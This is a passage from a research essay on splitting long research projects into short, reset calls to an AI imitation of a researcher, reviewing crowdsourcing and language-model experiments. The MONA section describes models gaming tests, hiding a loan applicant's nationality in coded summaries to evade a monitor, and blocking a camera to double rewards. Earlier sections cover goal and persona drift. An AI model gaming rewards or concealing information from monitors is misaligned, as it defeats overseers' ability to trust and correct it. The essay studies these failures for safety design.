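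The quotations themselves were useful, as an earlier experiment by the same group had found. So, at least for reading tasks, a laboratory should probably use a call's limited space for longer extracts from the source instead of another copy's argument for a conclusion. Parrish and colleagues note that debate may still help with highly technical questions.

### Results from paid crowds

Companies and researchers have long divided work among people they hire online, often for a few cents per task and sometimes with good results. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave 110 people one of three jobs: adding up ten prices on a receipt, sorting seven lines of numbers, or transcribing 30 seconds of speech. Each person did the job both in one piece and in small steps. In the divided receipt task, for example, people saw one price at a time and added it to a running total.

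Small steps led to fewer errors in all three jobs. In the study's statistical model, the share of wrong receipt totals fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent. The undivided receipt task took about 55 seconds, and dividing it added 19 seconds according to the model or 42 seconds according to the study's text. Dividing transcription didn't make it significantly slower, perhaps because people already stop and start the recording when the task is undivided. On average, 77 per cent of participants found the small steps easier.

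The experiment is good evidence that small steps can improve quality, but it avoids most of the difficulties a laboratory would face. Cheng and colleagues had already worked out how to divide each job, and the same person did all the parts. In the receipt task, the worker needed only a running total from the previous steps, and in few research questions can earlier work be reduced to one number.

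Writing a report is closer to research. Hahn and colleagues (2016) built a system, described in *The Knowledge Accelerator*, in which many people each contribute a small part and nobody has to understand the whole. Workers gathered information from the web, a machine-learning program sorted it into topics, and the system created new assignments from their findings. Spice (2016) reports in *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* that the team tested it on 11 questions, including how to unclog a bathroom drain and where to go on day trips from Barcelona. Each article cost about $100. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results, except on travel questions.

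This is probably the best result in favour of dividing the work, since the report had to be coherent and its structure came from the workers' findings. But people had already solved the problem of blocked drains and written about it online, so the workers only had to find, select and arrange good answers. A laboratory could use the same approach to review what others have written about deception in language models, but designing a new test for it is a different kind of task.

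The system also needed a component with access to the whole project. Here, that component was a program for sorting text, which had no stake in the conclusion. If a laboratory gives that job to a copy of its researcher, it has to trust that copy much more than the others.

Larger pieces can work well too. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) organised paid experts into sequences of separate tasks with planned handovers. These teams needed about half as many hours of work as teams that managed themselves. Each task was a job for a trained designer or engineer, which is much closer to an hour of a researcher's time than 90 seconds on an SAT question is.

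Some of the same researchers later argued that this kind of planning has limits because fixed workflows constrain complex work (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018, *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*). In Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*, Bernstein explains that open-ended goals "cannot be broken down into thousands of independent parts", because people have to adapt and revise their plans as they go.

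This is a strong objection to a laboratory that writes down its several thousand questions in advance. If the answer to question 40 shows that the models that seemed deceptive were only mistaken, most of the other questions may be pointless. HCH is more flexible, because the copy at the top can read the first answers before deciding what to ask next. But to revise the plan sensibly, she has to know how the project is going, so she needs more context and probably a longer call. Dividing the routine work and leaving the planning to a few better-informed people is a reasonable compromise.

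Developers have since adapted many of these methods for chains of language-model calls. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers for the design of such chains. How well models do divided work is a separate question from how well people do it.

### The cost of reading in

In all these arrangements, people first spend time understanding their task. If a call lasts *T* minutes and the worker needs *r* minutes to understand the task, the share left for useful work is 1 − *r*/*T*. This is 20 per cent for a relay player who reads for eight of his ten minutes, and 67 per cent for a researcher who reads for 20 minutes of an hour.

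One relay player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. A few times, reading such a document took his full ten minutes. The reading time *r* then equals the time limit *T*, so the useful share is zero and adding more players does not help.

Long relays can easily reach this point, because each player's notes give the next player more to read. Suppose the problem takes two minutes to read and each player's notes add half a minute. The first player has eight useful minutes, the second has seven and a half, and the seventeenth has none. The relay never gets more than 68 minutes of useful work, however many people follow. If the players instead keep the combined notes short enough to read in two minutes, everyone after the first has six useful minutes, and 41 players do about four hours of useful work.

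Good notes and self-contained subquestions both reduce *r*. In one relay, players realised that they needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. The next person could write that code in ten minutes without understanding the larger problem. The table shows how much *r* matters for a project that needs ten hours of useful work. The reading times in its second and third rows are invented.

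| Type of call | *T* | *r* | Useful share | Calls needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy notes | 10 min | 8 min | 20% | 300 | 50 hours |
| Good notes | 10 min | 3 min | 70% | 86 | 14 hours |
| Self-contained subquestion | 10 min | 1 min | 90% | 67 | 11 hours |
| Longer call | 60 min | 20 min | 67% | 15 | 15 hours |

These figures don't include the time it takes to write good notes or find a good subquestion. If every player spends two minutes tidying up for the next one, the useful share in the second row drops from 70 to 50 per cent, which is still two and a half times the share with messy notes. Time spent on notes is even more useful in a tree, where one copy can write an explanation that ten others use.

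Reading time also sets a limit on how short a call should be. In the earlier example of drift, a run of *T* hours has an expected 0.00005*T*² lapses. If each run spends *r* hours on reading, *W* hours of useful work require *W*/(*T* − *r*) runs, and the expected number of lapses for the whole project is

0.00005 × *W* × *T*²/(*T* − *r*).

For a fixed amount of useful work, the risk of a lapse is lowest when each call lasts twice the reading time (*T* = 2*r*). If reading takes 20 minutes, the safest call lasts 40 minutes. For 100 hours of useful work, ten-hour calls have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one lapse. One-hour calls reduce that to 0.7 per cent but take 150 hours in total. Cutting the calls to 25 minutes raises the total to 500 hours and the risk to 1 per cent, because the imitation spends most of its time reading and can drift while it reads. If there is also a constant risk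 of lapses, the best length is longer still. A laboratory that wants calls shorter than twice the reading time should shorten the reading first.

An AI system reads much faster than a programmer, so its *r* may be very small when measured in minutes. The formula still applies if the laboratory measures both *r* and *T* in steps or amounts of text.

Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016), in *Chain Reactions*, found that people completed simple writing tasks faster if they had just done another of the same type. Resetting an AI between tasks erases that advantage, but a laboratory could let one copy do a few practice tasks, save its state and start all the other calls from there, much as Shulman proposed for longer periods of study.

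### What small trees say about large ones

Defenders of factored cognition can reply that these experiments provide little evidence about HCH, because the trees were tiny and the people had hardly any practice. Ought's deepest arguments had about four steps, whereas Christiano's example of an HCH tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work. Ten million people might solve a hard problem that ten people can't solve in an hour.

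The point about practice is convincing. Ought concluded that it needed lasting teams that could become good at dividing questions, and it was confident that its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably. Training a team takes a long time, but a laboratory could train one imitation and copy it. All the copies would also follow the same conventions about notes and budgets, which Ought's participants never fully agreed on.

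The effect of a tree's size is harder to assess. A larger tree could have corrected the mistake about the high-school activists by asking how old each character was and sending copies to search every paragraph of the review. Much of the routine work in a large tree might also take people little effort. In another Ought project, a program stored people's answers to reuse them. After a person had worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the program could evaluate any other expression in that language by itself. But this worked because the language has exact rules, and there are no such rules for recognizing a reviewer's sarcasm.

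Large trees also have more places where an error like the one in the 41-player relay can go unnoticed, so it isn't safe to assume that what failed in a small tree will work in a large one. And if failures in small trees are only weak evidence about large trees, then so are successes such as the Knowledge Accelerator.

The laboratory's project might use 10,000 calls, each an hour long and carried out by an imitation of a skilled researcher, so the laboratory doesn't need an answer for trees with billions of calls. None of these experiments comes close to the project's conditions, but a fairer test than any of them would be affordable. Members of a practised team could work on the same kind of problem individually and by dividing it, with equal total hours, and then repeat the divided version with deeper trees. Ought expected that trees of depth 5 would reliably judge more kinds of claim than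 trees of depth 2. If a practised team found no such improvement, it would be much harder to blame the results on small trees.

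## Experiments on language models: does conduct worsen as runs lengthen?

A language model doesn't get tired or need practice in the way people do, but it may have other weaknesses that appear in long runs. It may also fail to behave like the researcher even at the start of a run.

### How closely models imitate particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built imitations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and everyone also filled in surveys and played games for money. To run an imitation, the group puts the person's record into a language model's input and tells the model to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, recall the original headline figure of 85 per cent. This is how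 often the imitations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, divided by how often the people matched their own answers when they took it again.

The latest version of Park's study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the figures needed to judge such a ratio.

| Who answers the survey | Matches the person's first answers |
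|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone gets the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Imitation that knows only age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Imitation with the interview | 69.4% |
| Imitation with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer to these questions achieves a ratio of 75 per cent. The best imitation reaches 92 per cent, about two-thirds of the way from the most common answer to the person's own consistency. This is a good result, but less impressive than either ratio suggests.

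A laboratory cares more about conduct than opinions, and the games come closer to measuring conduct. Players decided how much money to share, entrust to someone else or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the imitations with the fullest records were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The imitations leaned too far towards the choice that earns the most money, and the interviews didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, interviewing the researcher about scientific honesty might not make her imitation more honest.

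Peng's group found even less evidence that models capture individual differences. They invited 1,784 people to take part in 19 new studies and put the same questions to a "digital twin" of each, a model given the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They scored accuracy as one minus the error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts about the person, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, so the twins captured only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

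*Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, a 2026 study of personality questionnaires, reaches a similar conclusion. Many models achieve a low average error by giving answers close to those expected of anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but even it captured individuals only to a limited extent.

Park's newer results are more encouraging than Peng's on this point. Imitations with the full record agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64 per cent. Imitations based on demographics agreed with their own person 61 per cent of the time and with the uninformed model 75 per cent. Better models may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. Park's survey questions may also be closer to what people had already talked about, whereas Peng's studies deliberately covered new topics. Research constantly produces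 new questions, so a laboratory should probably expect results closer to Peng's unless it trains the imitation on the researcher's own work.

All of these imitations did very short tasks, such as answering a survey question or making one choice in a game. The studies therefore show roughly how faithful an imitation is in a call much shorter than an hour, but not whether it stays that faithful in a longer one.

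Each short call has to repeat the person's record, which takes up space, but a short record may be enough. Park's interviews averaged about 6,500 words, and when the group randomly removed 80 per cent of each one, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

### Agents that lose sight of their goal

The main experiments on longer runs use general-purpose assistants that aren't imitating anyone. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in. At each step, representing three months, the model read prices and news and bought or sold shares. Emails and news articles argued for the opposite goal, maximising profit, but never directly told the model to change its goal.

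The group measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went into suitable companies, compared with a run without any pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a drift score of 0.2. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps of pressure to cut emissions when their instructions simply told them to maximise profit. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift. Rewriting the instructions takes much less work than dividing a month of work into hours, so laboratories should try that first.

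A clear goal did not prevent drift when the task required the models to change course. In another version, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no more of the wrong shares than usual in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. The other models were also worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

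To find the cause, the group replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or piece of a word). This produced much less drift, so length alone wasn't the main problem. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. The more of these replies a model saw, the more it drifted, as though it were copying the pattern. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike's group calls the evidence suggestive.

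If they are right, resets help mainly by removing the model's past behaviour from its context. This matters most when the next step should differ from the previous ones, as when a researcher has to abandon a theory she has spent weeks defending. A reset before another routine calculation may achieve very little.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, every model stuck to its goal through 30 steps of pressure, with only minor fluctuations. They ran each experiment ten times, and a model with no failures in ten runs could still have a failure rate of up to 26 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence, but the improvement over the older models is clear.

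The newer models were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions of the models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The most difficult test combined a takeover with a change of goal after 32 steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. All the takeovers in the pressure experiment started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results don't show how often other transcripts would cause drift. In a second simulation, where models ranked patients in an emergency room, the effect of an inherited transcript depended heavily on the setting.

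These results strengthen the earlier concern that notes and files can carry drift past a reset. Several models in Menon's experiment invested new money correctly but left the old money in the wrong shares. Similarly, a fresh call might analyse new data correctly but keep using a table that an earlier call had distorted. The laboratory would have to assign some calls to check inherited work.

The group also tested changing a model's instructions while keeping its history. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and a version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting mostly did too. A laboratory that reuses one long-running imitation for a new question risks the same failure. A fresh call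 has no old goal in its transcript for the imitation to continue.

### Conversations that change a model's manner

A model's manner can also drift while its task stays the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the model's usual helpful manner. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close it is to its normal character.

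Another AI system then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. Models in an unusual character were more likely to answer harmful requests. The correlation between a model's position in one turn and the rate of harmful answers in the next was between 0.39 and 0.52.

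The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user just asked than on where the model was before. Technical questions and requests for bounded tasks kept the model in its normal character, while emotional confessions and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

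These results support narrowing the context more than shortening runs. A question about a proof probably keeps a model as steady on the fiftieth turn as on the first, and a strange question could unsettle it immediately. But each message in a conversation depends on earlier ones, so a long, distressing conversation produces more distressing messages. A reset may help by changing what comes next.

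These findings are harder to apply to an imitation, because its normal character is supposed to be the researcher's. Lu's group found that "researcher" is one of the roles closest to the assistant. Models told to play such roles typically adopted them but still described themselves as AI. A laboratory might therefore get a helpful assistant with the researcher's opinions, whose behavior could be stable without being faithful to the researcher's. But requests to write in a specific author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant. An instruction to write exactly like the researcher might have the same effect from the first message, and again after every reset.

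Lu's group also tried a remedy that doesn't require resets. Whenever a model's position on the axis fell below a set minimum, their software moved it back to that minimum. This produced nearly 60 per cent fewer harmful answers to prompts designed to change the model's character, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability. If the model were imitating a researcher, though, the same method would only keep it similar to the assistant. The laboratory would have to find a direction that represents the researcher, and it would need access to the model's internal workings.

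### Does a fresh start help?

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on resets. Laban and Hayashi split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

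Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39 per cent lower when models received an instruction in pieces than when they received it whole. Their best results fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on that answer when new information contradicted it. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

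Some of the loss might have come from splitting the instruction, so Laban and Hayashi also gave models all the pieces in a single message, as a list. The models performed 95 per cent as well as they did with the original instruction. The researchers then tested two ways of repeating information within the old conversation. One added a final message that restated everything, and the other restated everything so far at each turn. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

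| What the model receives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one fresh message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a full reminder | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with a reminder every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

A final reminder in the old conversation recovered only about half as much as a fresh message would have. With the reminder, the model had all the information it needed, so the remaining gap must come mostly from the old conversation. This is good evidence for resets, at least for these tasks and models.

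The list in this experiment was a perfect summary because it came from the original instruction. In practice, somebody has to write the summary, and a model that has already misunderstood the task may include its mistaken guesses. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. That request covers the user's information but not the model's conclusions. A laboratory could also keep the original question, the data and the model's conclusions in separate files, so that a new call to the model can read the first two without the third.

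In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that models perform worse in multi-turn conversations, but argue that this happens because the model misreads what the user wants, not because it lacks ability. They report a method that significantly reduces the loss in performance across several models. If clearer communication solves much of the problem, some long runs may not need a reset. Still, models do best when they have the complete request, and a self-contained subquestion already provides it.

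Some long conversations cause little trouble. When Laban and Hayashi gave models a ten-sentence text to translate, two sentences at a time, performance hardly changed. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translations valid, whereas in a word problem about snowballs, a new fact about melting changes the whole answer. Research is more like the snowball problem whenever a new result changes what the earlier ones mean.

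### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of a long history from the effect of mistakes in it. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models didn't have to plan or to recall anything from training, and most of them got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best of the first group they tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

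They then rewrote the history to include a chosen proportion of wrong answers and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more mistakes a model saw in its earlier answers, the more likely it was to make another, an effect the group calls *self-conditioning*. Very large models were still almost perfect on that turn when the history was correct, so its length hardly affected them, but they too got worse when it contained errors. A likely reason is that language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums tends to continue with another.

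A reset should reduce self-conditioning by hiding earlier mistakes from the model. When Sinha's group removed the earlier turns, models that answer without reasoning first showed less self-conditioning. Asking them to check their own answers didn't completely solve the problem.

Removing the history stops errors from becoming more frequent, but it can't make the first error less likely or correct a wrong total passed to the next call. That first error is a constant weakness of the kind described earlier, so the laboratory still needs to check the totals it passes along.

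Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Laban and Hayashi found that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the others, but the results can be reconciled because the tasks differed. The adding task gave clear instructions at each turn, whereas Laban and Hayashi's models had to combine pieces of a request and revise their earlier guesses. Reasoning seems to stop a model from copying its mistakes more reliably than it stops the model from building on a false assumption. False assumptions are probably the more common problem in research, so there is still a case for resets with newer models that reason first.

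### Short runs and short-sighted training

All the experiments so far change what a model sees while it works. Training matters too, as Carlsmith suggested in the argument about long-term goals. Suppose the laboratory divides a project into 10,000 one-hour calls, resets the imitation after each, and then trains it by rewarding every call when the final report gets a good review. This training reinforces whatever behavior helped the report get that review, including dishonest behavior. It can therefore teach every copy to contribute to a good review, even though no copy remembers the others.

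Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It changes reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes an AI system more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. Ordinarily, an action gets credit for the reward it brings immediately and for rewards that come later. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

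immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The training itself is short-sighted, or *myopic*, and all the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose an AI writes tests for a program in one call and the program itself in the next. The first call earns 1 point if its tests are correct, and the second earns 1 point if the program passes them. The program passes thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and very easy ones always. Ordinary training credits the first call with the points from both calls, which average 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for easy ones, so the AI learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the second call's result doesn't count towards the first. If the overseer gives 0.8 points of approval for thorough tests and 0.2 for easy ones, the first call earns 1.8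 points for thorough tests and 1.2 for easy ones, so the AI learns to write thorough tests.

Farquhar's group tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

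In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them. The applicant's nationality affected the rewards, and a monitor looked for any mention of it in the summary. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in a code that it could read when making the decision, while MONA did not. In the third experiment, MONA also prevented a much simpler agent in a grid world from earning extra reward by blocking a camera and then scoring twice.

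The loan experiment is especially relevant to a laboratory that relies on resets. If one call writes notes for the next and training rewards both for the final result, the notes may come to contain a code that no human editor notices. The standard forms suggested earlier would leave less room for such a code, but removing the reward for it would address the problem more directly.

MONA has two limits. It doesn't prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling the overseer what she wants to hear. It also requires the overseer to judge each action before seeing how it turns out. Farquhar's group found that when approval depended on outcomes, the cheating MONA had prevented could come back. A laboratory that waits for the final report before asking reviewers which calls were useful would therefore undo much of the protection.

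In MONA, a step ends whenever the agent receives a reward or a response it could act on, so an hour in which an imitation runs 20 experiments contains at least 20 steps. If the laboratory treats the hour as one unit and rewards its result, the imitation can still learn to cheat over several experiments within the hour, but training would give it no incentive to set up cheating in later calls.

A drawback of MONA is that the AI can learn only strategies that the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval. A research imitation might likewise suggest an experiment that every reviewer considers pointless, and the suggestion would go unrewarded under MONA even if the experiment worked. In the experiments, rough or noisy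 foresight could be good enough, but an overseer still has to provide it. At five minutes per call, approving 10,000 calls would take more than 800 hours, unless the laboratory trains another AI to give most of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend training current systems with MONA, because the risks from them are limited, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

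Training an AI only to reproduce a researcher's recorded answers avoids the problem of rewarding final results. But the researcher plans months ahead and wants her projects to succeed, and a faithful copy may reproduce those aims. Farquhar's group points out that short-sighted training removes only the incentive that the training itself creates, and a model may still pursue aims that come from its character. A copy that checks one lemma may therefore have a preference about whether the whole theorem is true.

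## Experiments on language models: the quality of divided work

Ought's volunteers answered small questions slowly and in small groups. A language model can answer thousands of such questions in a day, so researchers have tested much larger trees of questions with models than with people.

### Summaries of summaries

In an early test, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words. A program cut each book into passages, and the model reduced each passage to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until only one was left. When it worked on a later passage, it also received as many of the earlier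 summaries as would fit.

Christiano was one of the researchers, and the method is a simple form of amplification. People who hadn't read the book could train the model by comparing two summaries of the same short text. Having them read a whole book for each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much. As with MONA, the model had no incentive to help a later call earn a reward, because the training rewarded each summary separately.

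Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than its summaries of individual parts, because mistakes from every level of summarising ended up in the final summary.

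GPT-3 is a very old model, and a current one can read many novels in a single call, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. The mistakes are more instructive. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A better model could make the same mistake if it saw equally little.

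Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which small details across a book suggest growing love or resentment, but each is too minor for a chapter summary. Suppose there are 20 such details in 20 passages, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being included in its passage's summary. The chance that three or more are included in even the first round of summaries is under 8 per cent. The final summary could therefore miss a main theme of the book even if every summary were accurate.

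### Subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested how narrow context affects shorter tasks. They gave a model from the Claude 1.3 generation 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the fully divided version, the model wrote subquestions in one call ("When was the band Paramore formed?"), answered them in fresh calls that didn't include the original question, and combined the answers in a final call.

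The researchers compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In a third version, the model wrote the same kind of subquestions but answered them all in one context.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changes if the reasoning contains a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
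| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions barely lowered the model's score, but answering them in separate contexts lowered it by nearly four points. That drop erased a large share of the gain from reasoning over the 79.7 per cent the model scored when it saw worked examples and answered directly. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that were unanswerable without more context, then repeated them without fixing them.

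In return, the reasoning became more *faithful*, meaning that it better reflected how the model reached its answer. If a mistake planted in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. When a laboratory checks an imitation of its researcher by reading the tree of questions and answers, the conclusion needs to actually depend on those answers.

The last row of the table, where the user suggested a wrong answer, matters even more for conduct. Accuracy fell to about 65 per cent with ordinary reasoning and 73 per cent with separate contexts. If each of the laboratory's questions had either a wrong hint or none, dividing them would give better answers overall once about 35 per cent had a wrong hint. A manager who writes "we're hoping this test works" is giving this kind of hint, and narrow context keeps it out of most of the calls.

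This protection is incomplete, because in the final call the model can still ignore subanswers that don't fit the hint. A different source of bias, worked examples whose correct answer was always A, had little effect on any of the three methods. The evidence also comes from one old model and four sets of short questions.

### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When earlier researchers had reasoning models write out whole solutions, the models did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

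*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for every move. Each call received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call.

The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single call is right with probability *p* and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

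1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For a task of *s* steps, the chance of a perfect solution is this number to the power *s*. With *p* = 0.999, it depends very heavily on *k*:

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong moves expected in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,049 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 | 35% |
| 3 | about 0.001 | 99.9% |

A lead of three takes about three calls per move. Increasing it to four makes mistakes roughly a thousand times rarer again, so a task of a billion moves would need about four calls per move. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the task's length *s*, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without a single wrong move.

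The formula assumes independent errors, but a few moves didn't fit that assumption, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced the problem by discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs of confusion. When the researchers instead let a program repair badly formatted answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than chance would predict. A laboratory could use the same simple precaution against some shared flaws, but only those that leave a visible sign.

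The calls didn't need to be quite so short, because further division gains little once a call is short enough to be right nearly every time. If each move still has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, calls of ten moves would cost only about 1 per cent more by Meyerson's formula, whereas calls of 10,000 moves would get the whole sequence right only about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula leaves out the cost of reading the strategy again in every call, which favours somewhat longer calls.

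This puzzle is especially easy to divide. Every prompt included a strategy that was already known. Each step had one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for exact matches. The position of the 20 disks contains all the information the next call needs, so each call could pass on a very short message.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They were testing *execution* (following a plan), which they distinguish from *insight* (finding one). In early trials they also let models decide how to divide a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, another problem for which people have known a reliable method for centuries.

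They suggest that tiny steps would also make AI safer, because each call receives little information and is easy for people to audit. That agrees with the theory of narrow context, but their experiment measured mistakes in a puzzle where cheating had no benefit.

### A model that calls itself

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide a long input. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and at first gives the model only the input's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that searches the input, splits it and calls a language model on the pieces. The code stores the answers and can combine them without putting them all into the top-level call's context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related design that opens a separate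 context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer.

The main tests used GPT-5 as the top-level model and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls that handled pieces of the task. The researchers also tested a version that could run code but couldn't make those calls. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Task | Length in tokens | One ordinary call | Code only | Code and calls on pieces |
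|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of software | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 ($0.13)* | 58 ($0.18) | 62 ($0.11) |
| Questions that need several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0* | 88 ($0.44) | 91 ($0.99) |
| Label the entries in a list and combine the results | 131,000 | 44 ($0.14) | 36 ($0.37) | 56 ($0.43) |
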